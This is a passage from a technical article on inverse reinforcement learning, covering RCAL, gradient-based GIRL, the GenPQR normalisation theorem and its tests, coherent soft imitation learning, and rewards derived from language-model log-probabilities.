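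Varied transitions also helped in the experiments. On the highway, RCAL outperformed the same boosted classifier without the penalty even with only the expert's recordings. Its lead became large with the 1,000 random transitions that SCIRL's planner needed, and it reached SCIRL's final performance with shorter expert recordings. On the large random problems, RCAL did best of the methods tested. Its lead over the boosted classifier was slight with expert data alone and clear with random data.

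RCAL also needs no hand-made features. It builds its score function from 30 small decision trees, one per round of boosting. In each round, it lists the state-action pairs whose scores should rise or fall to reduce the loss, trains a tree to separate the two groups, and adjusts the scores by a small multiple of the tree's output. SCIRL's planner used 3,645 features on the same highway problem.

These tests favoured RCAL in one respect, because the true rewards were sparse in all of them. In random environments, RCAL's penalty also discourages scores that differ between the possible next states, even if the implied reward is zero. This happens because RCAL penalises the average size of the reward samples. In the problem with states G and B, CSI's samples for climbing were −1.7 with probability 0.3 and 0.1 with probability 0.7, so they average −0.44, but their average size is 0.58. Piot and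 colleagues present penalising the average size as an advantage, since a small penalty guarantees a small implied reward.

The loss is no longer convex, so boosting may stop at a local minimum. Piot and colleagues left a theoretical analysis to later work. RCAL returns a policy, so anyone who wants a reward still has to apply CSI's subtraction to the final scores.

### Using the expert's own variation

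Likmeta and colleagues knew of only two families of methods that need just a fixed set of expert recordings and no model: structured classification and policy-gradient methods. Pirotta and Restelli introduced the gradient approach in 2016 as GIRL (gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning), and Ramponi and colleagues refined it in 2020 as Σ-GIRL.

Both use the condition described earlier for continuous actions: if the expert is optimal, small changes to the parameters η of a policy fitted to the recordings leave its expected reward unchanged. That reward is θᵀμ(η), where μ(η) holds the discounted feature totals that the policy collects on average from the starting states. If D is the matrix whose columns are the gradients of these totals, the condition is

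Dθ = 0

GIRL excludes the zero reward by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. The observer must therefore know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. In their highway study, Likmeta and colleagues coded all three features as penalties: staying out of a free lane to the right, changing lanes, and driving close behind another car.

Suppose a driver's speed varies around an average, and we estimate from the recordings that a slightly higher average would add 2 units of progress for every 4 units of comfort lost. The condition 2θ_progress − 4θ_comfort = 0 then gives weights of 2/3 for progress and 1/3 for comfort, so the driver's average speed shows how they trade one against the other.

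More parameters give more equations, and estimation errors usually make them inconsistent. If the driver's following distance gives θ_progress − 2.2θ_comfort = 0, no weights satisfy both equations. GIRL minimises the squared length of Dθ, which gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. Σ-GIRL accounts for the noise in each entry of D. If the estimate for following distance were the more reliable, Σ-GIRL would move the weights towards that equation's solution, 0.69 and 0.31.

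The gradient for one feature comes from the recordings through the estimate

(1/n) Σ Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t,a_t) Σ_{l≤t} ∇ log π_η(a_l|s_l)

where the outer sum covers n trajectories, φ is that feature, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to η. If unusually fast choices tend to precede unusually large feature totals, the estimate is positive in the direction of higher speed. The expert's own variation thus replaces the untried actions for which SCIRL needs feature expectations.

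This is why the fitted policy must be random and differentiable. An expert who always does the same thing provides no comparisons, and a very consistent expert causes a milder problem. If the policy draws speeds from a bell curve with spread σ, the terms ∇ log π_η have a typical size of 1/σ, so the estimate gets noisier as the driver gets more consistent. The methods also need whole trajectories, because they combine each feature value with all the choices that came before it, whereas SCIRL and CSI can train on single transitions.

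If no permitted θ makes the gradient zero even with accurate estimates, either the expert is suboptimal or the reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. In that case, Likmeta and colleagues choose the reward that would change the policy's parameters least.

### Why the log-probability already explains the behaviour

An observer can learn much more from an expert who acts at random if the observer also knows how the randomness arises. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward) for the type of expert Cao and colleagues analysed, who gets a bonus of strength τ for being unpredictable. The method assumes τ = 1. If the true τ is unknown, the observer can recover only the reward divided by τ from the expert's choices.

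For this expert, a probabilistic classifier alone produces a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly: R(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes a in s. To see why, suppose for a moment that the future is worth nothing. An agent that looks only at the immediate reward then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(log π(a|s)), which is π(a|s). The value of each state, including the bonus, is

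log Σₐ exp( log π(a|s) ) = log Σₐ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0

so the future really is worth nothing, and the agent has no reason to plan ahead.

For example, if an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. Weighted by those probabilities, they average −0.50, which the 0.50 bonus for unpredictability exactly cancels.

CSI is closely related. If its scores are log-probabilities, and the logarithm of summed exponentials above replaces the maximum in its subtraction, the subtracted term is zero in every state. CSI would then return the log-probabilities unchanged as the reward, which would explain everything the expert does but contain no information about the consequences of actions.

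### How a normalisation selects one reward

Every other reward that fits the same behaviour differs from log π by potential shaping, log π(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]. GenPQR selects one of them by requiring the observer to state something about the reward in advance. The observer chooses a reference policy π₀ and a function g, and requires that in every state

Σₐ π₀(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s)

If π₀ always chooses a "do nothing" action and g is zero, the reward for doing nothing is zero. Economists often use such a rule, for example in John Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines. If π₀ chooses all actions equally often, the constraint fixes the average reward in each state.

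The main theorem states that exactly one reward satisfies the constraint and explains the behaviour. To find it, let Q be the solution of

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σₐ′ π₀(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) ]

The reward is then

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σₐ′ π₀(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s)

In the proof, averaging the shaped reward over π₀ and setting the result equal to g gives an equation for c. Its solution is the negative of the value of π₀ under the reward log π − g. Since π₀ is fixed, this value can be found by policy evaluation. The equation for Q is linear, with no maximum over actions, so GenPQR replaces planning with policy evaluation, as SCIRL does.

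Suppose an expert in the two-state problem moves out of state 1 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.8. A new calculation with γ = 0.9 shows that all four of the following rewards produce exactly this behaviour.

| What the observer assumes | State 1, move | State 1, stay | State 2, stay | State 2, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (log-probability) | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
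| "Stay" always earns 0 | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 |
| The two actions average 0 in each state | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Reward depends only on the state and sums to 0 over the states | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The last row uses a more general constraint from the paper's appendix. A state-only reward exists here because the expert prefers state 2 by the same odds from both states.

The rewards lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. If the two buttons swap effects, an agent with the second reward can press "move" in state 1, stay there and collect 13.86 at every step. An agent with the last reward goes to state 2. To predict behaviour in a new environment, an observer therefore needs a normalisation that is true of the expert. The theorem guarantees a unique answer even if the normalisation was chosen for convenience and is false.

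GenPQR's choice of normalisation is at least visible, so someone who knows the domain can dispute it, whereas CSI relies on the classifier's highest scores. Changing the normalisation requires only another policy evaluation, because the estimated action probabilities stay the same.

### From recordings to an estimate

GenPQR has two estimation steps. The observer trains a probabilistic classifier, such as a neural network, on the expert's actions and takes the logarithm of its predicted probabilities. The observer then solves the equation for Q by fitted Q-evaluation:

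1. Start with Q = 0.
2. For each recorded transition, compute the right-hand side of the equation for Q from the current estimate and the observed next state.
3. Train a regression model to predict these numbers from the state and action, and use it as the new Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds.

GenPQR needs K regressions, while CSI needs one. But GenPQR can work from expert recordings alone, without invented samples, because its expert eventually tries every action.

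The error bound for GenPQR differs in kind from those for SCIRL and CSI, which limit the expert's shortfall under the learned reward. It limits the distance between the estimated reward and the one that the normalisation selects:

‖R̂ − R‖ ≤ √C₁ · [ ‖Q̂ − Q̃‖ + ( 1 + γ√C₂/(1−γ) ) · ‖log π̂ − log π‖ ]

All distances are root-mean-square averages over the expert's states and actions. Q̃ is the exact solution for the estimated probabilities, so the two terms separate errors in policy evaluation from errors in classification. C₁ is the largest ratio π₀(a|s)/π(a|s). If in some state π₀ always chooses an action that the expert takes only 1% of the time, √C₁ is 10. C₂ also measures how well the recordings cover the states that π₀ would visit. Even in the best case, where both coefficients are 1, the bound multiplies the classification error by 10 at γ = 0.9.

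A second theorem splits the policy-evaluation error further. One part comes from stopping after K rounds and shrinks like γᴷ. Another comes from what the regression model cannot represent, and a third from limited data. The classification part gains a factor of 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability of any action, so the guarantee weakens as the expert becomes more predictable.

### Tests of GenPQR

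The experiments use a simulated environment with five-dimensional states, deterministic transitions and γ = 0.9. The expert follows the assumed model, and the true reward of one "anchor" action is zero. The main comparison is with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues that also starts from action probabilities but relies on recordings of the anchor action to estimate its action values.

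GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR was largest when anchor actions were scarce. With 200 short trajectories in which 16% of the actions were anchors, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and 25% anchors, GenPQR's error was 0.60, against 0.70 for DeepPQR. Raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut the number of anchor examples from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error then rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

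A wider comparison used 1,000 trajectories and five actions:

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, plain classification and neural networks | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, adversarial policy estimate and neural networks | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, same adversarial estimate | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR, plain classification and boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 0.35 |
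| Log-probability alone | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The adversarial estimate comes from training a policy against a network that is trained to distinguish it from the expert. Replacing this estimate with a simple classifier lowered GenPQR's error more than replacing DeepPQR with GenPQR did. The classifier also predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the adversarial method, which fits the large multiplier on the classification error in the bound. The poor result for the log-probability confirms that a reward can explain behaviour and still be far from the true one.

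The choice of regression model also mattered. GenPQR did worse than DeepPQR when it used boosted trees. Stopping early may have contributed, because that version ran only four rounds of fitted Q-evaluation, which leaves 66% of the initial error (0.9⁴). The neural version ran eight rounds, which leaves 43%. Part of this error cancels when GenPQR subtracts the average over actions.

In a last experiment, the observer estimated the normalisation from data. Besides recordings with 20 possible actions, the observer had a separate sample of states and reward outcomes without the actions. From that sample, the observer can estimate the expert's average reward in each state, then set π₀ to the expert's own policy and g to this average. With 5,000 outcome trajectories, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor action and 2.25 for DeepPQR. With only 100 trajectories, using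 the outcome data was no better than using the anchor action.

In each of these tests, the normalisation was correct and the expert's randomness had the assumed form. The results therefore measure how well GenPQR estimates a reward when its assumptions hold, but not how much a wrong normalisation would distort the estimate on recordings of people. The comparison also left out SCIRL and CSI, and the paper does not cite Klein and colleagues.

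### What happens with a deterministic expert

GenPQR requires every action to have positive probability. The experts in the SCIRL and CSI experiments don't meet this requirement because they always take the same action in a given state, which gives every other action a log-probability of minus infinity.

A common remedy, which the GenPQR experiments also use, is to keep the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. This makes the calculation possible, but with a deterministic expert the lower limit determines the size of the reward. In the two-state problem with rewards that average zero in each state, a lower limit of 0.01 gives rewards of ±2.30, and a lower limit of 0.001 gives ±3.45. We can't determine from the data which is right. Untried actions also have no recorded transitions, so the regression has to extrapolate, as LSTD-μ does in SCIRL.

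GenPQR therefore suits experts who vary, such as drivers or patients' doctors, and leaves the original problem of a perfectly consistent expert unsolved.

### Improving a copied policy with its own reward

Watson and colleagues use almost the same inversion for a different purpose. Their method, coherent soft imitation learning, starts from a cloned policy and improves it with reinforcement learning, so it needs a reward that leads to good behaviour and not necessarily the expert's own. The reward is

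R(s,a) = α [ log π(a|s) − log p(a|s) ]

where π is the cloned policy, p is a prior policy that chooses actions uniformly, and α sets the scale. The full inversion also contains shaping terms, which they drop because these don't affect the optimal policy.

Comparing the cloned policy with the prior determines the reward in unfamiliar states. Suppose there are five actions, each with a prior probability of 0.2, α is 1, and the cloned policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 and each other action 0.025. The rewards are log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and log(0.025/0.2) = −2.08. In a state without data, the cloned policy should equal the prior, so every action earns zero. Following the cloned policy in familiar states earns 1.15 per step on average, so an agent that has strayed from them gains by returning. CSI can have the same effect, but subtracting a constant from all its scores reverses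 it. The cloned policy's log probabilities can't be shifted this way because the probabilities must sum to 1.

The method also works with continuous actions, since it needs only a probability density and doesn't have to search a list of actions. The density should return to the prior away from the data, but Watson and colleagues found that ordinary neural network policies tend to predict extreme actions there. They added a wide final layer with periodic functions, which makes the network behave more like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to the prior far from the data.

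In a small test problem with one goal and one forbidden state, the cloned policy matched the expert's score of 1.237. When random wind disturbed the movements, the expert's score fell to 0.052 and the cloned policy's to 0.002, while coherent imitation scored 0.044. In another windy problem, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning slightly outperformed coherent imitation, scoring 0.111 against 0.107. On simulated tasks with a 27-dimensional robot hand, coherent imitation matched or surpassed the cloned policy, while several competing methods that learn the reward and policy together became unstable.

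The improvement requires more interaction with the environment or suitable extra recordings. Watson and colleagues also had to keep the new policy close to the cloned one, because training diverged when they used the uniform prior at this stage. They acknowledge that their reward is tied to the environment of the demonstrations, but consider this a reasonable compromise when the aim is to teach one robot one task.

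### Rewards from a language model's scores

A language model is also a classifier that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, training on human text amounts to plain classification of an expert's choices. The next state is the old text with the token added, so the inverse Bellman step involves no unknown transition probabilities and needs no regression.

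Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, treat the scores as action values and invert them to get what they call an endogenous reward. They tested it on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. Computed from a model of about seven billion parameters with no further training, the endogenous reward averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data. The endogenous reward led by far on chat, with 84.7%, but scored 56.7% on mathematics, below three of the four trained models.

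*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives an identity that helps to interpret such results. When the rewards of all tokens in a response are summed without discounting, the value terms cancel between neighbouring tokens. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is the log-probability of the response plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Ranking responses to one prompt by this total is then the same as ranking them by their probability under the model.

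Reinforcement learning with such a reward and the usual bonus for unpredictability would return the original model, just as planning with CSI's exact reward returns the classifier. Without the bonus, maximising the reward favours the most probable responses. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with a mild penalty for changing it too much, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They show that repeating the procedure gives no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

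Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the original model's possible loss grows with the square of the response length, while the improved model's grows only linearly. This seems to contradict Piot and colleagues' conclusion that estimating a reward only adds errors, but the two analyses measure errors differently. The language-model theorem uses the largest error in any log-probability, over all texts and tokens, and assumes perfect planning. Piot and colleagues average classification errors over the expert's states and allow for errors elsewhere. Li, Xu and colleagues also warn that the model may reward its own biases and factual mistakes.

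Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total reward and training favours short responses. To avoid this, Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the log-probability under an earlier copy of the model, saved halfway through its training on demonstrations. This resembles the comparison with a prior in coherent imitation, but the reward now measures how much the log-probability changed during the second half of that training.

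They tested the method on four models with four to eight billion parameters. For the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, an AI judge preferred the new responses to the original model's in 60.6 to 62.7% of comparisons, depending on the benchmark. Without the subtraction, the figure fell to between 46.0 and 49.8%, so reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse. When they gave the whole reward at the end of the response instead of token by token, Llama still won 57.9 to 60.8% of comparisons, but the same change brought Mistral 7B's win rate below 50%. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) deals with length differently, by using the average log-probability per token as the reward.

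*Beyond Imitation* presents training on demonstrations as a special case of inverse soft-Q learning, a method from 2021, and does not cite Klein and colleagues. The related-work section of *Generalist Reward Models* does not mention them either, although the paper's central step is CSI's subtraction with a softened maximum.

The old ambiguity also remains, because the text does not determine the scores. As in the two-state problem, adding 10 to every score at one point in a text leaves the predictions unchanged, but it raises the reward of the token chosen there by 10 and lowers the reward of the token before it by 10. *LC-ERD* (2026) applies the same inversion and concludes that it "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity", but the reward is unique only for a given set of scores.
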